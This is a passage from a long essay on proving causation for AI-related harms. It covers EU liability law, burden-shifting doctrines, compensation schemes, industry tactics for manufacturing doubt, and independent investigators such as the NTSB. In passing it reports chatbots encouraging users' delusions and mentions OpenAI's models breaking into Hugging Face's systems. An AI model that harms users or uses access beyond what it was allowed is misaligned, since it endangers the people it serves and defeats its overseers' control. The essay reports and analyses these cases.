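Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. The cutoff date is hard to apply to a chatbot that launched years ago and has had several new models since. Courts have not yet decided whether a new model is a new product, as claimants will argue, or an update to the old one, as developers will argue.

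A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally cannot use it against a company until national law contains the same rules. Member states have until 9 December to pass those laws. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law, which was published on 27 October. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. An Austrian injured by a new AI product in January might therefore have to rely on the old law.

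### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion law in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The law covered fault-based claims and would have helped people whom the product rules leave out. According to EUbusiness, companies could have brought claims, developers and users could have been sued, and privacy would have been among the interests covered.

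The woman whom two AI systems wrongly flagged for fraud suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, so she cannot claim under the product rules. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have sued the lender for carelessness and used the new presumptions, provided national law recognised her loss.

The proposal also let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems for a person who was only considering a claim. Henderson Chambers' *New EU liability rules on AI* (2022) explains that the person first had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The defendant could rebut this presumption, for example by proving that something else was to blame.

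The proposal's "presumption of causality" let a court presume only that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Art of Service's *EU AI Liability Directive* reproduces its conditions. The claimant first had to establish the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output gave rise to the damage. The presumption would have helped a job applicant rejected by a hiring system, who could easily show that the rejection kept her from getting the job. It would have done little for someone who says a chatbot made him ill, because he would still have had to prove that the chatbot's reply caused the illness.

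Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The argument resumed in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates what companies do but gives injured people no right to compensation.

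Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants the new law to cover testing and development. The product rules leave a gap there, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. They also allow only natural persons to claim, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have used them after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

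### When the evidence has been destroyed

Judges have long held missing evidence against the person who made it disappear, a practice called adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

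American federal courts are stricter about electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the claimant must show that the company lost data it should have kept for an expected lawsuit, that it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and that nothing can replace them. Even then, the jury may presume that the data were unfavourable to the company only if the company *intended* to deprive the other side of them. Before 2015, some courts accepted negligence. If Tesla's crash data had never been recovered, the judge's finding that Tesla was merely negligent would not have justified this presumption.

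A company can defeat the inference by showing that it deleted the data before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Routine deletion after 30 days will often qualify. This defense is much weaker if the company had received a letter asking it to preserve its logs, although deleting them by mistake would still not prove intent.

An adverse inference also can prove no more than the missing record would have. If a chatbot developer destroyed a conversation on purpose, jurors could assume that the chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions, but they would still have to decide whether the encouragement made the user ill.

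### When nobody can tell which company did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove which of them had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his.

The same court extended this idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989) and refused to excuse even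 a company that could prove this.

Market share was a fair measure because DES pills had the same formula, so a company that sold twice as many had probably caused about twice as much harm. Chatbots and voice-cloning tools are not interchangeable. If one tool blocks most attempts at fraud and another blocks none, their market shares are a poor measure of how much fraud each has caused. The nearest parallel to DES would be several companies offering the same downloadable model, but even they may add different filters.

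The rule also determines only which company pays, so it doesn't help a claimant who knows whose chatbot he used but can't prove that it harmed him.

### Paying for a probability

Under proportional liability, a defendant pays a share of the claimant's losses equal to the probability that it caused them. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this in *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006), which concerned a smoker who had worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. An expert put the probability that asbestos was the cause at 55 per cent, and the employer had to pay 55 per cent of the damages.

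The case for this approach is clearest across many claims. The invented study found 30 admissions per 100,000 heavy users, 10 more than expected. Suppose each patient lost $90,000 and the chatbot caused exactly the 10 extra admissions. It would then have caused $900,000 of harm.

| Rule | Each of the 30 patients receives | The developer pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| The patient must prove that causation is more likely than not | Nothing | Nothing |
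| The developer must prove that it is not, and fails | $90,000 | $2.7 million |
| Proportional liability | $30,000 | $900,000 |

Only proportional liability makes the developer pay for the harm it caused, which gives it the right incentive to make the chatbot safer. But the 10 patients harmed by the chatbot get a third of what they lost, and the other 20 get money for relapses they would have had anyway. The payments are also only as accurate as the probability used to set them, and one third is a minimum.

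Partial compensation can be unpopular. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer who had exposed a worker to asbestos was liable only for its share of the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Within three months, Parliament restored the right to full compensation from any one of those employers.

Loss of chance reaches a similar sum by treating the chance itself as the thing the claimant lost. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when he still had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. The man died, and the jury valued the full loss at $875,000:

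Award = $875,000 × 0.375 = $328,125

Under the ordinary rule, the family would have received nothing, because the patient would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis. The House of Lords rejected such a claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent.

This approach could suit a case where a chatbot persuades someone with a treatable cancer not to see a doctor, because good statistics exist on how delay affects survival. The developer could rebut the claim by showing that the delay made no difference to the patient's chances. But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so a claimant would have to convince a court to extend it to software.

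### Schemes that do not require individual proof

Some governments handle certain injuries outside the ordinary courts. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, uses a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. A person whose injury matches the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. For example, a 2017 revision added the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome if it begins between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccination.

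The government can rebut the presumption by proving that something else was the more likely cause. An unknown or hypothetical cause doesn't count, so the government cannot just argue that people sometimes develop the syndrome for no apparent reason. People whose injuries are not in the table can still claim, but they have to prove causation.

The programme pays medical costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and it has paid out about $5 billion. It knowingly compensates some people whose injuries were not caused by a vaccine. Although the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a link between flu vaccines and Guillain-Barré syndrome, the government later added the syndrome to its list of presumed vaccine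 injuries.

The scheme Congress set up in 2000 for American nuclear weapons workers with cancer uses a calculation instead of a table. Officials estimate the worker's radiation dose and the probability that it caused the cancer. Because that probability is uncertain, they use the 99th percentile of the estimate, which means they think there is only a 1 per cent chance that the true probability is higher. If this figure is at least 50 per cent, the worker receives $150,000 and medical care. A worker can therefore qualify even when the best estimate is only 20 per cent.

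For some groups of workers, the records are too poor to estimate a dose. Workers in these groups can receive the same payment if they have one of 22 listed cancers. Usually, they must also have at least 250 days of qualifying work. The missing records count against the government, whose contractors should have kept them.

Under a similar scheme, better research could deny the invented man compensation, which is an odd result. The best estimate for him from the invented study is one third. If the study followed 100,000 people in each group, the 99th percentile would be about 66 per cent, and he would receive $150,000. If it followed a million in each group and found the same rates, the 99th percentile would fall to about 46 per cent, and he would receive nothing. Claimants under such a rule have a reason to prefer weak evidence, while developers have a reason to pay for large studies.

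Neither scheme would transfer easily to chatbots. Each year, about 200,000 ChatGPT users would have a first psychotic episode even without using it. A table that presumed ChatGPT caused these episodes would cost $30 billion a year at $150,000 per person. The scheme would need to be limited to a much less common kind of use, such as long conversations in which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed a delusion, and only the developer's logs could show who qualified.

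### Whether the burden should shift

Presumptions make concealment less profitable. Suppose a claimant sues a developer for $10 million and has an 80 per cent chance of winning with the developer's logs, but a 20 per cent chance without them. Losing the logs saves the developer an expected $6 million. If their absence triggers a presumption that restores the claimant's chance to 80 per cent, the developer saves nothing by losing them.

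This argument supports presumptions that a company can avoid by keeping and disclosing its records. The EU's presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult is harder to defend, because it can apply to a company that has disclosed everything. Its supporters can answer that the company chose to sell a system nobody fully understands, and that it can study the system, insure against claims and spread the cost across its customers. That is a good answer when causation is hard to prove because the model is opaque, since the developer can do something about that. It is weaker when the uncertainty is about the claimant's mind, because the developer is not responsible for how hard psychosis is to explain.

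Businesses expect the new rules to be expensive. *Product liability extended*, from the association of German chambers of commerce (DIHK), predicts that people will be more willing to sue. DIHK represents the companies that would pay, and more lawsuits would not be a bad result if valid claims currently fail for lack of evidence.

There is better evidence that liability can drive out useful products. By the mid-1980s, American families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the whooping cough vaccine then in use. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. This happened under ordinary rules of proof, and it was why Congress created the vaccine programme. Lawsuits could similarly drive out a small company with one medical chatbot, but the largest AI developers could absorb far more claims before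 withdrawing a product.

A developer that expects to pay whenever a user with a history of psychosis relapses might restrict who can use its chatbot, for example by making it end the conversation as soon as someone mentions such a history. That would prevent some harm. But if the chatbot also persuades some of these people to see a doctor, others would become ill because it had turned them away, and they would find it even harder to prove the cause.

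## How interested parties dispute causal findings, in both directions

If the claimant bears the burden of proof, a developer can win by keeping the cause of the harm in doubt, without showing what the cause was. That doubt is worth money to the developer even if it privately accepts the claim. Tobacco companies kept causation in doubt for decades. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents, which show what they believed at the time.

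### What the tobacco companies knew

In January 1954, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer, that research pointed to many possible causes, and that numerous scientists questioned the statistics. They also promised to pay for research.

A year earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published studies for the company and concluded that they tended to confirm the link. In 1958, three scientists from the British industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, in the sense of being "an indispensable link" in the chain of events, or a but-for cause. In 1969, staff at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product".

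A scientist with no stake in the answer could have raised any of the 1954 objections in good faith. An objection can be correct even when it serves the interests of the person raising it, so it has to be judged on its content.

### Demands for certainty

West Virginia's attorney general and 26 colleagues wrote in a January 2026 letter about climate evidence that "certainty is an essential element of expert admissibility standards" (McCuskey, 2026). The ruling they cited requires judges only to keep out speculative and unreliable opinions. In *Daubert* (1993), the leading US case on expert evidence, the Supreme Court wrote that "arguably, there are no certainties in science". Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires only that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable.

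A sound objection names the standard that applies and describes evidence that would meet it. A chatbot developer can fairly say that three previously healthy patients in Tennessee are too few to establish that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. Insisting on a randomised trial with psychosis as the outcome would be stalling, because nobody is likely to run a trial that large and risky.

### Rival causes

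Listing "many possible causes," as the cigarette makers did, is not evidence for any of them. A rival cause deserves attention if it was present in the case and is strong enough to produce the harm. In a comparison between groups, it must also be more common among the exposed. Nobody could show this for Fisher's hypothetical smoking gene.

To count against the suspected cause, a rival cause also has to explain the harm without it. The earlier suicidal thoughts that OpenAI cites in *Raine* may have acted alongside ChatGPT. A developer can fairly point to the invented man's cannabis use, but to use it as a defence, the developer has to explain why the cannabis would have put him in hospital that June without the chatbot.

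### Paying for research

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry involvement usually has a smaller effect. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, although they mostly did as well as other studies on standard quality checks. A reader who looks only for technical errors may therefore miss the bias, which can come from the choice of question or comparison, or from leaving results unpublished.

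There does not yet seem to be a similar count for research on chatbots, but companies do fund some of it. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. Research involving a company can still produce unflattering results. For example, OpenAI employees co-wrote the MIT study that linked heavier use to loneliness. But a company could fund ten honest trials of five minutes' use a day and find almost no harm, and those trials would not show how chatbots affect people who talk to them all night.

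Governments also commission research that suits them. In 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report playing down the dangers of climate change, to accompany a proposal to repeal the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. According to Carbon Brief, five researchers chosen by the energy secretary wrote it in two months. The department said its own scientists had reviewed the draft, but emails released under a court order suggest this review changed little. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists critical of the report, describes the five researchers' replies to hostile comments as almost entirely non-substantive. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the law in how it set up the group.

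Funded research is more trustworthy if the researchers published their plan before they collected data, could publish without the funder's approval, and let critics check the data. These conditions are meant to protect independence, which the Energy Department's report entirely lacked.

### Withholding data

In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, scientists at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and closed their laboratory in 1984.

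School districts suing Meta made a similar allegation in court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025. According to the filings, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, then ended the project without publishing the results. Meta said the study's method was flawed. It may well have been, because the participants knew they had stopped and may have expected to feel better. But publishing the study with the flaw explained, or running a better one, would have been easier to defend than saying nothing for five years.

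Outside researchers on chatbots face the same difficulty, since they cannot repeat OpenAI's analyses of its users' conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to hand out people's chats, but it does not justify withholding totals or refusing to run an analysis that an outsider has designed. The privacy objection is weakest if the developer quotes its logs when they help it. For example, if the developer in the invented man's case announces that its chatbot told him 60 times to see a doctor, it can hardly argue that the rest of his log is too private for his own expert to read.

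### Attacking the method or the researchers

In 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had about twice the usual risk of lung cancer. The Tobacco Institute, the American industry's lobby group, publicised a claim that he had made a serious statistical error. According to an internal memo from that summer, a scientist working for the German industry said that Hirayama was correct and that the institute knew it.

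Criticizing a study's method is useful if the critic identifies the error and shows how much correcting it changes the result. Attacking a researcher's motives can't show that the work is wrong, though it does give others a reason to check it. American judges, scientists and politicians have spent most of 2026 arguing about a case in which critics did both.

### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

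The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* explains subjects such as epidemiology to judges, who have cited it in over 1,700 opinions. The Federal Judicial Center, which does research and training for the federal courts, produces it with the National Academies. The fourth edition appeared on 31 December 2025 with a new chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, both affiliated with Columbia University.

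On 29 January 2026, McCuskey and the other 26 attorneys general, all Republicans, asked the center to withdraw the chapter. They argued that it put the judiciary on one side of pending lawsuits. Eight days later, the center's director, Rosenberg (2026), replied in a single sentence, without giving a reason, that the center had "omitted" the chapter.

The National Academies kept the chapter on their website even after 21 attorneys general wrote to them in February. In June, an opposing coalition of 23 attorneys general objected to the removal in a letter to the Federal Judicial Center, according to the Maryland Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Brown Joins Letter to Federal Judicial Center* (2026). In July, President Trump attacked the chapter and ordered officials to look at the Academies' funding, as Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate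 science chapter, will review process*. On 7 August, the Academies took the chapter down pending an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) says the review is about how the chapter was produced and "not about the validity of climate science". A spokesperson expected the review to finish by the fall, but the Academies do not appear to have published a result.

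The critics' best argument concerns a third person, Michael Burger. He works with a law firm that represents many of the cities and counties suing oil companies, and he was the lead author of a 2020 law review article that Wentz and Horton co-wrote. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, quotes emails that a Republican-led House committee released in September. They indicate that the Academies first invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on that article. In March 2023, the committee overseeing the manual decided that his litigation work made it "inadvisable for Mike to author it", but he continued to contribute "behind the scenes", as he put it.

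Critics have also measured how much of the article was reused in the chapter. Pielke, in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*, used the AI model Claude to compare the texts and found an overlap of 41 to 48 per cent in the sections on attribution methods. The Oversight Project, a conservative group, put the match at 23 per cent for the chapter, according to The Daily Signal's *How Left-Wing Climate Plaintiffs Have Hijacked the Federal Judiciary*. Wentz and Horton were entitled to reuse their own work, and they disclosed it in a footnote. They also thanked Burger for his feedback. But a judge reading the chapter would not have learned that a claimants' lawyer had helped to draft it after the committee ruled him out as an author. Nobody should accept a chapter on tobacco ghostwritten by a tobacco company's lawyer, to use Pielke's comparison, and the same rule has to apply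 here.

The complaint about sources is weaker. The Montana Department of Justice (2026), writing for the 21 attorneys general, pointed out that the chapter cites at least three people who gave expert evidence for claimants in 2025. Lawyers often call on the leading researchers in a small field, so leaving them out would have removed important work. The authors could have disclosed those roles in a sentence. McCuskey's group also complained that the chapter ignored the Energy Department's climate report. David Faigman, a law dean, told Eos that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not need to include opponents of vaccination. The attorneys general would have done better to cite disagreements among attribution scientists.

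Wentz and Horton responded in February 2026 with *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*. They say the only finding they presented as settled was that humans are causing climate change, which Chevron's lawyer accepted in court in 2018. They add that American judges have cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, their main source, in at least 48 opinions without doubting its credibility.

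The attorneys general also claimed that one passage gives judges a three-part test for deciding who caused an injury. The passage is about experts who apply a regional trend to one place. It suggests that a judge "could" ask whether scientists have attributed the wider pattern to climate change, whether the effect varies too much from place to place, and whether the expert is applying that pattern to a particular location. These questions are a reasonable check on the step from general to specific causation, and they could exclude a weak expert as easily as admit a good one.

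They do not mention Burger in their defence, which also predates a criticism of the chapter's accuracy. According to Pielke, the chapter quotes the Intergovernmental Panel as reporting greater confidence "in extreme-event attribution", when the panel's sentence was about changes in weather and climate extremes. If he has quoted both texts correctly, the chapter contains an error that was easy to fix, on the point most likely to matter in court.

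The critics were therefore right about how the chapter was written, and they found at least one apparent mistake, but they did not show that its basic science was wrong. The critics have interests too. McCuskey called the chapter's removal a "win for domestic energy production", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026), and his letter acknowledged that he and his colleagues had brought some of the lawsuits the chapter discussed. Schachtman (2026) argues in *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* that commitment to a cause can bias people more than profit does, and he admits that he had not read the chapter.

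### Claiming too much

The same commitment can lead people to assert a cause that they haven't established. In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. A lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had hired Wakefield two years earlier, and his fees eventually exceeded £400,000. The paper did not disclose this. It described the children as previously normal, but the journalist Brian Deer later found that five had documented developmental concerns before vaccination. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

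Research done for a lawsuit can be legitimate, because sometimes nobody has studied the product before and a claimant has no other way to get evidence. But the other side needs to know who paid for the research, how the researchers found their subjects, and whether they left out any analyses they ran.

Newspapers spent years covering the claim that the vaccine caused autism, and much of the coverage was about parents who had noticed symptoms soon after the injection. Children receive the first dose at about the age when parents often notice the first signs of autism, so thousands of families would have seen symptoms soon after the injection even if the vaccine were harmless. Danish researchers later followed 537,000 children and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated. A reporter who writes that a man became psychotic "after" ten weeks with a chatbot leaves readers to make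 the same mistake of inferring cause from timing, unless the reporter also states how many people become psychotic in any ten weeks.

Either side can overstate its case by quoting selectively from a genuine chat log. Suppose the invented man's log contains 6,000 replies, of which 45 endorse his suspicions about the neighbours and 60 urge him to talk to a doctor or his family. His lawyer could fill a page with the endorsements, and the developer could do the same with the good advice. OpenAI has complained of selective quotation in *Raine*. To prevent this, both experts should have the whole log and agree on what counts as an endorsement before they read it. They should also keep the dates, because 45 endorsements in the last fortnight would mean something different from 45 spread over ten weeks. One excerpt is enough to support a narrow claim, such as that the chatbot once told a patient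 to refuse his medication.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers can gain by naming AI as a cause of layoffs. An executive who says AI has made the company more efficient sounds better to investors than one who admits to overhiring. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, suspects that some firms are trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", according to Fortune (2026).

The figures usually cited come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The monthly figures here are from Human Resources Director's *AI emerges as most-cited reason for job cuts* (2026), Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The October row is calculated from CFi.CN's statement that November's figure was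 more than 16 times as high.

| Period | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | about 4.5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | at most 1,312 | at most 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

A few large announcements can move the monthly figure for job cuts attributed to AI, so a single month is a poor measure of what AI is doing, even if the announcements are honest. AI did not become much worse at people's jobs between May and October and then recover in November. The longer trend is also ambiguous. Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 per cent in the first 11 months of 2026, while total cuts fell by 41 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI may be displacing more workers while other causes fade, or employers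 may be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

In 2025, employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job cuts, a seventh of the number they blamed on AI. Economists found this hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI-washing' job cuts*. Companies may have preferred not to criticise the president's trade policy.

"Because of AI" can also mean several things. Software may now do the work, managers may expect it to do the work later, or the company may need the money for AI investment. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) attributes 21,000 cuts at Oracle to the need for investment money. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60 per cent said they had reduced staff in anticipation of AI. In all three cases, AI is a but-for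 cause of the layoffs if the company would otherwise have kept the workers, but AI has replaced them only where software already does the work.

Independent data are more useful than announcements. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs found no economy-wide link between jobs' exposure to AI and employment, but companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply, according to Fortune (2025). AI may have caused the sharper cuts, or companies under financial pressure may talk more about AI. A sceptic can ask an employer which tasks the software took over and when, then check whether the company has advertised the same jobs again or moved them abroad.

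### Questions for either side

A few questions work equally well on a developer, a claimant, a campaigner or an employer:

- What result would make you give up the claim? Someone who cannot name one is not relying on evidence.
- Would you accept the same method if it had given the opposite answer? McCuskey's group objected to authors who had taken sides, but wanted the chapter to cite a report by five researchers chosen by an administration with a policy to defend.
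- What did you leave out, and can your opponent see it? This applies to unpublished studies, the rest of a chat log and the analyses that found nothing.
- How often would this have happened anyway? The invented man's sister needs the relapse rate among similar men who do not use chatbots, and an employer needs to know how many people it would have laid off without AI.
- Are you still making the claim you started with? If his sister's lawyer begins by saying that the chatbot caused the psychosis and ends by proving that it made existing delusions worse, she may still win, but for a smaller harm. If the developer moves from "it never said that" to "he was already ill", it has conceded the first point and should have to prove the second.

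## Investigators and experts who do not answer to the parties

Neither side has much reason to answer those questions fully, so someone independent needs the power to ask them. A few institutions have produced causal findings that opposing sides accepted, or at least stopped disputing.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents, including some road crashes. It can't fine anyone, write regulations or award compensation. Its founding law, *CHAPTER 11* of the U.S. Code, makes it independent of other agencies and allows no political party more than three of its five seats. The board can subpoena witnesses and records, and a court can enforce the subpoena. METR, by contrast, could investigate Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic agreed.

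The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 staff and handles roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it relies on companies to explain their own machines. Under NTSB's *The Party System*, a manufacturer can join an investigation as a "party" and send engineers but no lawyers. The engineers help gather facts and check the factual report for accuracy. The company can also propose findings, which become public, but it takes no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. In 2018, the board removed Tesla from its investigation of Walter Huang's death after the company published its own account blaming him, though Tesla said it had withdrawn.

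The form that parties to an NTSB investigation sign excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers. This keeps litigation out of the investigation, but a manufacturer with a great deal at stake can still take part, while the victim's lawyer cannot.

Another section of the U.S. Code bars litigants from using any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a court in Washington state struck a report and the parts of an expert's opinion that depended on it. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines the barred report as the one that contains the probable cause. Litigants can generally still use the investigators' separate factual reports. A company therefore risks less by cooperating than it would if the board's conclusion could decide a lawsuit,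 and the injured person still gets the investigators' measurements.

The board's independence and authority have limits. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Brown sued. The board also can't make anyone follow its advice. It has recommended several times over two decades that aircraft carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft, but the aviation regulator had still not required it when the board's chair testified about the 2025 collision over Washington (*NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*).

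### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, was steering. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives a probable cause for each crash:

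| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond, because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on BlueCruise | The driver did not respond, because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone, while overrelying on and misusing BlueCruise |
| Contributing | The car could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle; that vehicle was in the centre lane | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford's design allowed that speed |

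In both cases, the car in front had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, although one of those cars then hit the barriers. That is good evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision. The board also found that Ford's camera-based monitor restarted its distraction timer whenever a driver glanced at the road, and couldn't distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road.

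Ford was a party to both investigations, but the board still criticised its design and recommended two changes to it. Overreliance is the weakest part of the board's causal explanation, because it implies that the drivers would have paid more attention if they had been steering. The board cites research showing that drivers do other things more often when such systems are on, but the probable-cause statements don't estimate how likely either crash would have been without BlueCruise or assign percentages of blame, as a jury might have to.

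The board learned of the crashes 19 and 30 days after they happened, partly because Ford's cars did not report airbag deployments to Ford. The board's report took another two years. In 2017, the board had asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that such cars should record. In 2026, it closed that request as unmet and asked for a new recording rule instead.

### The breast implant panel

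Accident investigators are good at reconstructing one event, but American courts in the 1990s had a different problem. Thousands of women said that silicone breast implants had given them lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and other connective tissue diseases. Juries had awarded some of them millions of dollars before anyone had completed a large study of whether implants could cause these diseases.

Sam Pointer, the federal judge in Alabama who was coordinating the cases, used Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a court appoint its own experts. A selection committee helped him find candidates. In 1996, he appointed the immunologist Betty Diamond, the epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, the toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and the rheumatologist Peter Tugwell. They spent two years reviewing published and unpublished research, and heard from experts for both sides.

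In late 1998, the panel reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Hulka and two colleagues later published a pooled analysis in which the risk ratio for all definite connective-tissue diseases was 0.80 (range 0.62 to 1.04), so even the top of the range was far below a doubling of the risk. Lawyers for both sides questioned the four scientists on video so that courts across the country could use the testimony. A committee of the Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 1999, and most of the remaining claims over these diseases were settled or dismissed.

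Claimants' lawyers discovered that Tugwell had financial contacts with one of the defendants during his appointment and asked Pointer to remove his work. Pointer found no bias and refused, but earlier disclosure would have avoided the dispute. By the time the panel reported, Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, had already filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a plan worth $3.2 billion. The panel assessed only the diseases it was asked about, which did not include a rare lymphoma that regulators later linked to some textured implants.

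A judge could appoint a similar panel for the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, since California law also allows court-appointed experts. But a panel can only review existing research, and if it met now, it would probably have to report that nobody knows whether chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. That finding would help OpenAI, because the claimants have the burden of proof.

### An institute that both sides pay for

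The Health Effects Institute was set up in 1980 to produce the air pollution research that was missing in a similar dispute. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry pay for it in roughly equal shares, but neither chooses the scientists or approves the results. One committee selects the studies, and a separate one reviews them.

Its best-known test concerned the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, the Harvard researchers found in 1993 that people in the most polluted city died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the cleanest. The EPA relied partly on this result when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, and Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

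The institute offered a solution, and Harvard gave the data to a new team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the analysis and then tried many alternatives. In 2000, it reported a ratio of 1.28. But it also reported that the link was stronger among people with less education, both in Six Cities and in a larger study it checked at the same time. In the larger study, sulphur dioxide also appeared to matter.

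The carmakers who paid half the cost had no reason to want this answer, which made it harder to dismiss. But the argument continued, and in 2018 the EPA itself proposed restricting its use of studies whose raw data were not public, which would have affected Six Cities. A court threw out the final rule in 2021.

Chatbot research faces the same obstacle, because developers keep their logs private. OpenAI's grants for mental health research don't solve this, since OpenAI decides who gets them. An institute with mixed funding could hold the logs and the linked health records, and let a second team check any result either side disputes.

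### Agreeing on the method before the result

An independent researcher can still choose, without meaning to, the analysis that gives the most interesting answer. Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all, and a researcher tests 20 unrelated measures of harm, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

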